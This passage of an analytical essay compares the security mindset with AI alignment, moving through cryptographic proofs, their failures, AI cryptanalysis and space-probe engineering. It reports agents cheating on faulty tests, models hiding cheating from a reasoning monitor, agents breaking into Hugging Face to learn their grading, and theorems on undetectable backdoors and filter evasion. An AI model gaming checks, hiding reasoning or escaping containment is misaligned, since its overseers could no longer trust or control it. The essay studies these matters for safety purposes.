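Repeatedly multiplying the odds of success moves the probability along a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Advice that improved his odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, would raise his chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement in odds would raise another project's chance from 15% to about 47%.

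Coral concludes that nobody can add security to a badly founded project later. Someone with the deeper skill has to be in charge from the start, or at least be a trusted co-founder. She expects a secure version of a new kind of system to take at least two years or 50% longer than a careless version, whichever is less. If the same is true of AI, a developer in a race will be tempted to skip the extra work.

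The curve's shape follows from arithmetic, but placing a project on it takes judgement, and the dialogue simply assigns Mr Topaz his terrible odds. One reader objected that to justify such a number, Coral would have to make a million similar predictions and get only one wrong. The same reader cited PayPal, whose founders did not foresee fraud but succeeded largely because they became good at fighting it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's later book for relying on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The criticism applies at least as well to a dialogue, because its author decides which characters are foolish.

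Another reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* asked whether lax security might be a sensible choice for most companies. Banks, for example, can afford to lose some money to fraud every year. Coral partly agrees, saying that fixing bugs as they appear is fine for software that can't destroy anything important. Her advice applies to AI only if AI failures would be too severe to learn from.

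### Optimisation without an attacker

Passwords need protection because people try to steal them. An AI developer might have no enemies, so it isn't obvious why the same thinking should apply. When Amber says the difficulty is facing a clever adversary, Coral says this is almost right, but the important part is the optimisation.

She imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, for which there are about 10^2,400 possibilities. If 10^100 of these make the program misbehave, only one input in 10^2,300 is bad. A program that received a billion random inputs every second would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one, because the attacker does not choose inputs at random.

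A search algorithm doesn't choose at random either. Suppose there are a million possible solutions to a programming task, and the highest-scoring one passes the tests by cheating. A random pick has a one-in-a-million chance of being the cheat, but a program that tries every solution and keeps the best will select it every time, without any malice. The second dialogue therefore extends Coral's warning to any complex system under "strong external or internal optimization pressures".

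The argument from computer security applies to AI only if three things are true. The AI, or the process that trains it, must search a large range of options. Some of those options must break an assumption that safety depends on. Those options must also score well, because a search has no particular tendency to find flaws that don't improve the score. Most of the disagreement is about how often dangerous options score well.

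Yudkowsky gives an example of what deep security would mean for AI. Developers who leave an AI improving itself overnight, and rely on an operator to stop it if it improves too fast, are assuming that it cannot become dangerous faster than the operator can react. He would instead have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked the result. This replaces the assumption about speed with an assumption that the system measures its improvement correctly, which he considers a better problem to have.

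He also tried to write a safety story for a neural network. Some settings of the weights would produce a system that kills its programmers, so the story would have to explain why training only reaches a certain region of settings and why that region contains no such system. He admitted that his version was still too vague. Coral's password story relies on numbers that an engineer can look up or measure, but nobody has comparable numbers for the region that training reaches.

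### Attackers, rewards and the model itself

People who call AI safety adversarial may mean that outsiders attack the model, that training exploits flaws in the reward, or that the model works against its safeguards. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

Nobody disputes that outsiders attack models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that getting harmful answers past a model's safeguards had become harder, but that users still sometimes managed it. Computer security applies almost unchanged to these attacks, because attackers learn from one another and adapt. But a model doesn't necessarily have bad aims of its own just because outsiders can trick it.

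Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the grading. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this happened. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

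Vaid's own experiments tested whether cheating spreads between AI agents that can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

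A designer who knew only the 7% figure and assumed that agents fail independently would put the chance of all four members of a team cheating at 0.07^4, or about one in 40,000. The shared record invalidates that calculation, just as a way of reading the disk defeats all seven keys at once.

The models' weights did not change during these experiments, so the results show agents gaming a check while they work, rather than training that rewards gaming. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. But in one experiment without a planted cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, after being told that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted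 cheat.

The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers set 100 agents to work on mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, some had found a way to cheat and shared it with the rest. Other agents then began auditing the false proofs and warning their peers without being told to.

The claim that a model works against its own safeguards is the most serious, and the evidence for it is harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat on the tests. The research nonprofit METR investigated, but there was so much material that its team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol,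 one of the models involved. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

These agents got past barriers that people had set up, apparently for the sake of a score, which makes the incident partly a case of reward hacking. Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents probably found the message board they used only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how far they corrupted one another.

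According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, alignment researchers mostly saw the break-in as a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. The essay argues that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will take further research and investment. Both groups can be right. An engineer with Coral's habits would not have let security depend on the agents not wanting to get out.

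### Pope's objection

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that machine learning is not much like computer security, or like rocket science. He listed things that engineers can do to neural networks but could not do to a rocket or a cipher:

- They can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance.
- They can train copies of a model on separate tasks, record how the weights change each time, and add the changes together to get one model that is good at several of the tasks.
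- They can join parts of different models without retraining them.
- They can double a model's size, leave everything else alone, and usually find that it still works, often better than before.

A rocket with its fuel tanks randomly doubled in size would explode. Rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol would usually produce nonsense or a security hole.

A related argument is that neural networks tolerate small errors better than conventional programs do. One wrong character in a program can stop it from running or expose every account on a server. A small change to a network's weights usually changes its output only slightly, and training relies on this because it improves the network through many tiny adjustments. If small errors affect an AI's aims as little as they affect its abilities, slightly flawed training should produce a slightly flawed AI rather than a hostile one.

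Pope also argued that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if an alignment technique works 99% of the time, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) will not adapt to defeat it. Pope accepted that users attack models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he thought developers should aim never to create such an AI, rather than try to build something that could withstand it. He also doubted that an AI has to be perfectly robust, since even a very moral person would act badly under enough pain or hunger. He thought it matters more whether the person, or the AI, tries to avoid such situations.

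His last point was that everyone can see when a cipher has been broken, but alignment researchers rarely get such clear evidence. For example, some worried about "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that could take over a training process. One researcher constructed an artificial case with 16 dimensions in which a demon formed. More than two years later, another tried a version with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons are less of a problem in larger systems. People still disagreed about what either result meant for real networks.

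### The replies

Some of Pope's critics said he was attacking something other than the security mindset. He had defined it as the belief that intuitions from computer security are good predictors of how hard or valuable alignment research will be. One critic pointed out that Schneier's essay starts with an example about sending ants by mail and describes a habit of asking how things can fail. Engineers can have that habit whether or not their product still works after its layers are swapped. Another critic answered Pope's joke about a parenting book based on the security mindset by pointing to childproofing, where parents do look for what could go wrong.

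This is a good defence of Schneier's habit. It works less well for Yudkowsky's dialogues, which do carry over conclusions about difficulty, such as that the work takes extra years and that few people can do it. Pope's list is a reason to doubt that those conclusions transfer.

Networks' tolerance of swapped layers is a weaker reason to think that they are safe under optimisation. Nobody chose the swap for the harm it would do, whereas Coral's kilobyte program was in danger only from inputs that someone had chosen. An image classifier, for example, can cope well with random noise and still fail when someone calculates a tiny alteration to fool it. Pope's examples also concern what a network can do, and don't show whether its aims would survive the same changes.

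Pope and one critic agreed that training isn't an adversary trying to trick anybody. It searches for a network that scores well on a given measure and dataset, and whether the result is hostile depends mostly on which measure and data the developers chose. They disagreed about how many of the possible choices would lead to a hostile AI. Pope was optimistic because models that have already learned from huge amounts of text tend to generalise sensibly from limited instructions.

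The experiment by Baker and colleagues counts against part of Pope's case. The monitor caught cheating until its verdict became part of the reward, after which training favoured cheating that the monitor missed. Gradient descent had not changed, but it was optimising a different score. Pope's 99% technique may well stay at 99% if nothing in training rewards getting around it. A detector that developers also train against can become ineffective, like the security measure he contrasted it with.

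Claude Opus 5.5's record fits Pope's view better, because the model kept to a rule in conditions that led most of the others to break it. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

A sceptic who sided with Pope added that the security mindset is itself biased. People who dismiss a failure look foolish if it happens, but warnings that prove wrong are forgotten and do little harm to those who gave them, so people have an incentive to list every possible disaster. The sceptic said that the first experiment on optimization demons got far more attention than the reassuring one that followed.

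Security professionals don't all share Yudkowsky's pessimism either. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira interviews Zack Korman, who works in AI security and once worried about AI doom. Korman now expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of risky systems. He could accept everything Coral says about a design's flaws and still expect people to get a second try.

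## Security proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers turn safety stories like Coral's into mathematics. In provable security, they prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that people believe to be hard. A proof of this kind has four parts:

- The attack game states what the attacker may do and what counts as winning.
- The hardness assumption names a problem that researchers believe nobody can solve with realistic resources.
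- The reduction is a method for turning any successful attacker into a solver for that problem.
- The bound is a formula that limits the attacker's chance of winning, given how much computing it does and how much data it sees.

If the assumption is true, the proof rules out every attack that the game allows, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### One scheme from start to finish

LibreTexts' *CPA-Secure Encryption Based On PRFs*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a simple example in which Alice and Bob share a short secret key k and want to exchange many messages.

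Alice and Bob could completely hide the text of a single message with a one-time pad, which is a random string as long as the message. Alice XORs the message with the pad, writing 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. Bob XORs the result with the same pad to get the message back. An eavesdropper learns only the message's length, because any message of that length could have given the same result with some pad. But each pad is good for only one message, so Alice and Bob would need as much secret pad as they have text.

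A pseudorandom function F gets round this. It turns the key k and an input r into a string F(k, r), and to anyone without the key these strings look random. For each message m, Alice picks a fresh random value r of n bits and sends

(r, F(k, r) ⊕ m)

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Bob knows k, so he can recompute the pad F(k, r) and recover m. An eavesdropper sees r but can't compute the pad from it.

In the attack game, the attacker chooses q messages, one after another, and receives a reply to each. A hidden coin toss at the start decides whether all the replies are real encryptions or random strings of the same length, and the attacker must guess which. Its advantage is the probability that it answers "real" when the replies are real, minus the probability that it answers "real" when they are random. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. The textbook Joy of Cryptography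 describes a related game in which the attacker submits pairs of messages and must tell whether the replies encrypt the left or the right message of each pair.

The hardness assumption is that nobody without the key can tell F from a huge table of truly random values. The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an attacker A does well at the game. Build a program B, whose task is to tell whether a sealed box contains F with a secret key or a random table.
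2. B runs A. Whenever A asks for an encryption of m, B picks a random r, asks the box for its value at r, XORs that value with m, and gives A the result along with r.
3. If the box contains F, A receives exactly what Alice would have sent.
4. If the box contains the table, A receives messages hidden by truly random pads. As long as no r comes up twice, every pad is new, and the replies are no different from random strings.
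5. B gives the same answer as A. So either B can tell F from a random table, which contradicts the assumption, or A owes its success to a repeated r.

A repeated r does real damage. The two messages share a pad, so XORing their ciphertexts cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the messages. Among q messages there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^n chance of sharing an r. This gives the bound:

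advantage of A ≤ advantage of B + q(q − 1)/2^(n+1)

The collision term is about q²/2^(n+1). With n = 128 and q = 2^48, or about 280 trillion messages, it is 2^−33, roughly one in nine billion. With n = 64 and q = 2^32, or about four billion messages, it is one half, so the proof no longer guarantees much. (The actual chance of a repeat is then about 39%.)

The other term, B's advantage, has no such formula. In practice F is usually a block cipher such as AES, which nobody has proved secure. People trust it because attacks on it have failed for a quarter of a century. Unlike a random table, a block cipher never gives the same output for two different inputs, and this difference adds a second collision term of about the same size.

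In the game, the attacker cannot alter messages on the way to Bob. Someone who flips a bit in the second part of a ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, and Bob cannot detect the change. A bank that protected payment orders with this scheme alone could lose money even if the proof is correct.

### Sweet32

Older block ciphers, such as Triple-DES and Blowfish, use 64-bit blocks. 2^32 such blocks total 32 gigabytes, which a fast connection can carry in less than an hour. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) used this to build a working attack in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*.

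They attacked CBC rather than the textbook scheme. CBC is an older method that mixes each encrypted block into the next message block before encrypting it, and it has a security proof with the same kind of bound. When two encrypted blocks are equal (a collision), an eavesdropper can compute the XOR of two message blocks and, if they already know one, recover the other. According to the researchers' website, *Sweet32*, stealing a login cookie takes about 785 gigabytes of traffic. That much traffic should contain roughly 300 collisions, but each 4-kilobyte request held only two blocks of cookie among about 500 known ones, so fewer than one collision in a hundred was useful. In one test they recovered a cookie after 30.5 hours.

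The proof had given the right limit, but people had ignored it. In their slides, Bhargavan and Leurent quote a 2011 warning by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway that users of 64-bit ciphers should change keys long before encrypting 2^32 blocks. An international standards body allowed up to 2^32 blocks per key, and web browsers never changed keys during a connection.

### Where proofs have failed to protect

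In other cases, attacks succeeded even though people kept within the bound. Rogaway himself designed OCB2, a scheme published in 2004 that encrypts a message and detects tampering in a single pass. It came with a proof and became an international standard in 2009. Its flaw went unnoticed until 2018, when Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who had seen one suitable ciphertext could forge another that the receiver would accept. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to reading messages. The proof relied on a component that is secure only if the rest of the scheme uses it in a certain way, and OCB2 broke that condition when it processed the last block of a message.

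The KRACK attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, did not contradict any proof. Researchers had proved that WPA2's opening exchange keeps the key secret, and separately that its encryption is secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could replay one message of the exchange to make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the device's message counter. The counter serves the same purpose as r in the textbook scheme, so resetting it made pads repeat. The key stayed secret, as had been proved, but the proof had no step in which a device installs a key.

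An attack game usually gives the attacker messages and ciphertexts, but not the time each computation took. To sign with RSA, a widely used public-key system, a computer raises a number to a secret power. A simple method goes through the secret exponent bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that someone who timed many such operations could work out the key.

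The hardness assumption can be false. SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against future quantum computers, relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. Its users also had to publish what the map does to certain points. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this extra information and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret in an hour on a laptop. The general problem of finding such maps is still hard as far as anyone knows, but SIKE's security depended on an easier version also being hard.

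Some security proofs replace a real component with an ideal one. The usual proof for the Fiat–Shamir method, for example, treats a hash function as truly random. The method starts from a protocol in which one computer proves to another that it ran a program correctly by answering unpredictable random challenges. To avoid the back-and-forth, the first computer generates the challenges itself by hashing the conversation so far. But a real hash function is a program that anyone can run and that other programs can contain. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov built a program that computes the hash as part of its own work, and used it to produce a proof of a false result that the system accepted. Cryptographers had known of artificial counterexamples since the 1990s, but this one broke a standard proof system.

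A machine-checked proof would probably have exposed the error in OCB2, because it could not have passed the checker without showing that the condition held every time the scheme used the component. It would not have helped in the other four cases, where the fault was in the trusted base: the model of the protocol, the model of the machine, the assumption, or the ideal hash.

### Koblitz and Menezes against the proofs

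The mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes collected failures like these and concluded that cryptographers were overselling their theorems. Their 2004 paper, *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces confusing and misleading papers. But the version published in 2007 finds that in some cases the formal argument agrees with common sense.

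Much of their criticism concerns the attack game. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they found surprising uncertainty about which definitions are right, and wrote that even elegant ones leave out many types of attack. Their later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, covers protocols described too loosely for a proof to establish much, and leaks such as the one Kocher used.

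They also criticised loose reductions. In the textbook example, B does hardly more work than A, so the scheme is about as hard to break as F. If B instead had to run A 2^40 times, the proof would guarantee only that breaking the scheme takes 2^88 steps, even if solving the hard problem takes 2^128. Cryptographers often called a scheme "provably secure" without calculating how much security the proof guaranteed for keys of practical size. Loose reductions are still common. PQShield (2026), assessing the new encryption standard ML-KEM, notes that its reductions are looser against quantum attackers but judges that they still provide sufficient confidence.

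In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on a shared key, with a security proof. An older protocol, MQV, had no such proof but checked that each key it received was valid. Krawczyk left this check out of HMQV to make it faster, because the proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes then found a mistake in the proof, as well as attacks on HMQV that the check would have stopped.

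Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 that the critics had misunderstood theoretical cryptography, and that faulty proofs and careless readings of good ones are no argument against rigour. Ivan Damgård replied more mildly, urging theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a proof means in practice.

The HMQV dispute offers evidence for both sides. The proof had persuaded Krawczyk, a leading cryptographer, to remove a useful safeguard. But because he had written down exactly what he was assuming and why the protocol should work, Menezes could identify the step that was wrong. An informal argument for removing the safeguard would have been much harder to refute. The dispute supports Coral's habit of keeping extra layers of defence.

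### AI and cryptanalysis in 2026

Cryptographers trust a hardness assumption when capable people have tried to refute it and failed. In 2026 AI models began to find attacks that those people had missed. HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review at NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For HAWK's smallest keys, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who found a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether such a symmetry could be found until the model found one. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that HAWK's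 designers withdrew it from NIST's competition.

The same model sped up the best attack on a version of AES weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody can run the attack, because it needs encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages. At first the model would not work on the task because it considered any improvement impossible. Once prompted to keep looking, it found the faster attack in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

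On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about problems on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The papers are based on work by unreleased Claude models. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make the schemes efficient. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of these lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

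The result matters because it changes how much security people expect at larger sizes. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, a review group of independent cryptographers found that the standards' quantum security would grow much more slowly with size than people had believed, if someone scaled them up in a certain way. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost some long-term confidence in structured lattices but gained confidence in unstructured ones. The NTRU Prime Risk-Management Team (2021) had already listed structured lattices, in a comparison of lattice schemes, among the known avenues of attack that no theorem rules out.

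Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that weakening a hardness assumption is not the same as breaking a scheme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the review group still recommended moving to the new standards and combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. The group also wanted systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) had given similar advice after a much more alarming quantum attack on lattices turned out to have a mistake in its ninth step.

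Some cryptographers welcomed AI attacks on cryptography. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are the only thing that would make people trust it more. In a comment quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once, the timing could hardly be better, since the world is only now moving to new algorithms.

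### What would play each part for alignment

The events of 2026 show how provable security helps even when an assumption looks doubtful. The doubt was about a short, public mathematical problem, so outsiders could assess the doubt within a day of publication, and engineers knew which standards relied on the problem. An alignment proof of this kind would need its own game, hard problem and reduction.

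An attacker wins the encryption game by guessing a coin toss, and a few lines of code can check the guess. An alignment game would need a formal definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues concede is hard to give. For now, developers use stand-ins such as human ratings and written principles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that these stand-ins move the alignment problem into the specification rather than solve it. The game would also need a list of permitted moves. KRACK and Kocher's timing attack used moves missing from the list, and an AI that acts on the world has many more such moves available.

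It is even less clear what would serve as the hard problem. A natural candidate would be an assumption such as "training of this kind does not produce a model that deceives its evaluators". This is close to what the proof was supposed to establish, much like Coral's rejected premise that nobody can guess the password. The assumption also changes with every new model and training method, so it can't be tested by decades of attacks as AES has been. As Pope pointed out, failures in alignment are also rarely as clear as a broken cipher.

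A reduction is possible where designers build a hard problem into the system. Suppose a laboratory robot will synthesise a chemical only if the order carries a human supervisor's digital signature. To get the robot to act without the supervisor's key, an AI would have to forge a signature or find a fault in the robot. If the signature scheme is secure and the robot works as designed, even an AI far more capable than its supervisors could not do this. But the proof would cover only the signature check and not the AI's aims, so the AI could still persuade the supervisor to sign, steal the key or find another laboratory.

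The textbook reduction worked because Alice's scheme calls F at one known place, so B could put the sealed box there. Engineers can do the same with a lock they designed, but not yet with the trained network behind it, which has no such place.

### Proofs about the limits of AI assurance

Cryptography protects secrets with problems that are hard to solve, and a dishonest AI developer could also use such problems to hide things. Cryptographers have used the same tools to prove that certain checks on AI systems cannot work.

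In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any application by slightly altering the application, for instance the last digits of the amount requested.

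One theorem covers a bank that can only run the classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The bank's accuracy tests will therefore give the same results for both. Even someone who has seen applications altered to trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one without the key.

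Other theorems apply even when the bank can inspect everything. A trainer using a method called random Fourier features can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given the whole model and the training data. The trainer follows the method and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer, assuming instead that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data. These models are much simpler than the networks behind chatbots, so the theorems do not show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model.

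Undetectable backdoors affect efforts to certify that small changes to an input never alter a classifier's decision. If such a backdoor exists for the training method, there is a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, although someone with the key can fool it on every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure on them. This takes a lot of computation, and it doesn't work if the bank hired the company for its expertise, because the bank then has no procedure of its own to insist on. Adding noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive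 it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to solve, however many computers work on them. If such puzzles exist, then for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Each harmful request is concealed in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve.

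Further theorems change the conditions:

- If the model and a malicious user share a secret key, no efficient filter can spot the user's prompts, even one with as much computing time as the model. This requires only one-way functions, a weaker assumption.
- If the user knows just a public key belonging to the model, the same holds as long as public-key encryption is possible. The filter may know the public key too.
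- For any model, there is another that runs at a similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful and no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This again assumes time-lock puzzles.
- A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail, if there are watermarks for AI-written text that survive the same kinds of rewriting.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. This goes further than their theorems, each of which shows only that some model exists for which filters fail. They accept that the model in their main theorem behaves in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real threats before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed only theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016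 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when the model's origin is unknown. It is weaker evidence about a model that its developers trained and can examine, because the prompt filters in the theorems do not have full access to the model's weights.

Other limits come from computational complexity. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Such worst-case results don't rule out proofs about particular systems. For example, people routinely prove that particular programs will eventually stop, even though no program can decide this for every program.

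A common objection to the backdoor theorems is that they need an attacker who deliberately hides something. Christiano and colleagues proved in 2025 that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if a very strong form of code-scrambling exists, but in their proof the attacker chooses the function that the model computes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) phrases the critics' objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is the standard training algorithm. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that ordinary safety training can take over the attacker's role.

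Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on the attacker instead. Many backdoors enter a model through poisoned data, which are training examples an attacker has labelled to teach the model a secret trigger rule. The proof is a short reduction. If training on the examples installs the rule, the training procedure is a method of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover a close approximation of the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

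Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the key was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The theorem does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used in training, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. It also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an attacker can make such inputs very rare.

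## Space probes and getting it right the first time

HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme before anyone depended on it, because cryptographers publish new designs and wait for others to attack them. The builders of a Mars lander can test its parts on Earth, but they can't test the complete landing until the lander reaches Mars. Yudkowsky had this problem in mind when he compared alignment to a space probe that its builders can no longer reach.

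### What makes a problem one-shot

A one-shot problem is a task in which nobody can repair or retry the first serious failure. Space missions often meet three conditions that make such a task hard:

- A failure is irreversible.
- Nobody can fully reproduce the real conditions beforehand.
- A failure may close the channel through which people would have sent a repair.

A single chance matters less when people can rehearse. A pianist gets one attempt at a concert but can practise on the same piano in the same hall. In *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky contrasts this kind of rehearsal with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness, and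 exploded when the engine started. The engineers knew the physics of every material involved. They could test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber on Earth could keep it weightless for eleven months.

Whether a task is one-shot also depends on whose task it is. The loss of Mars Observer ended the mission for the scientists who had spent years on it, but NASA could try again. NASA's next Mars orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, carried instruments developed for the lost probe, and the agency's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) counts that mission as an extraordinary success.

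A project can be able to recover from some mistakes and still be unsafe. Yudkowsky gives the example of a new shoe company, which can redesign a shoe many times but usually cannot start again once its money runs out.

Being able to try again makes success much more likely. Suppose each attempt at building a new machine has a 30% chance of working. Ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10), even if the engineers learn nothing from their failures. To match that with only one attempt, they would have to cut the chance of failure from 70% to 3% before they started.

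### How spacecraft engineers prepare

NASA's assessment team described space missions as a "one strike and you are out" activity, because one mistake can end a mission even when thousands of functions work correctly. Much of spacecraft engineering is meant to ensure that a mission can survive a single mistake.

Engineers leave margins between what a system should have to endure and what would make it fail. They also add redundancy, such as a second computer or a second signal that can trigger a step if the first never arrives. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a lander with too little margin and too little redundancy. At an early design review it had a weight margin of 15%, when 25% would have been prudent, so engineers spent time saving weight when they could have been reducing risk. Most steps of its descent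 had only one trigger, and if that trigger failed, the descent could not continue.

Fault protection is software that detects faults and responds without waiting for instructions from Earth. If it can't solve a problem, it usually puts the craft into safe mode, switching off everything inessential, keeping power and communications running, and waiting for instructions. This works well on a long cruise but is useless during a landing, because the craft can't pause its descent. Mars Polar Lander's descent was meant to last about five and a half minutes, less time than a radio signal needed to reach Earth.

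On the ground, engineers follow the rule "test as you fly, and fly as you test", which means testing the craft in the configuration it will have in space. They also spread risk across missions. Orbiters study a planet before anyone tries to land on it, and technology missions test new equipment before an expensive science mission depends on it. After launch, controllers can send new software to the craft.

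All this takes time and money. Launch windows to Mars last about a month and come every 26 months, but the closing advice from NASA's team was "If not ready—do not launch." The team pointed out that if the launch date, rocket, scientific payload and budget are all fixed, only margins and risk can change. Mars Polar Lander and its sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, together cost about as much to develop as Mars Pathfinder, and the team judged the pair underfunded by at least 30%.

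### Two losses in ten weeks

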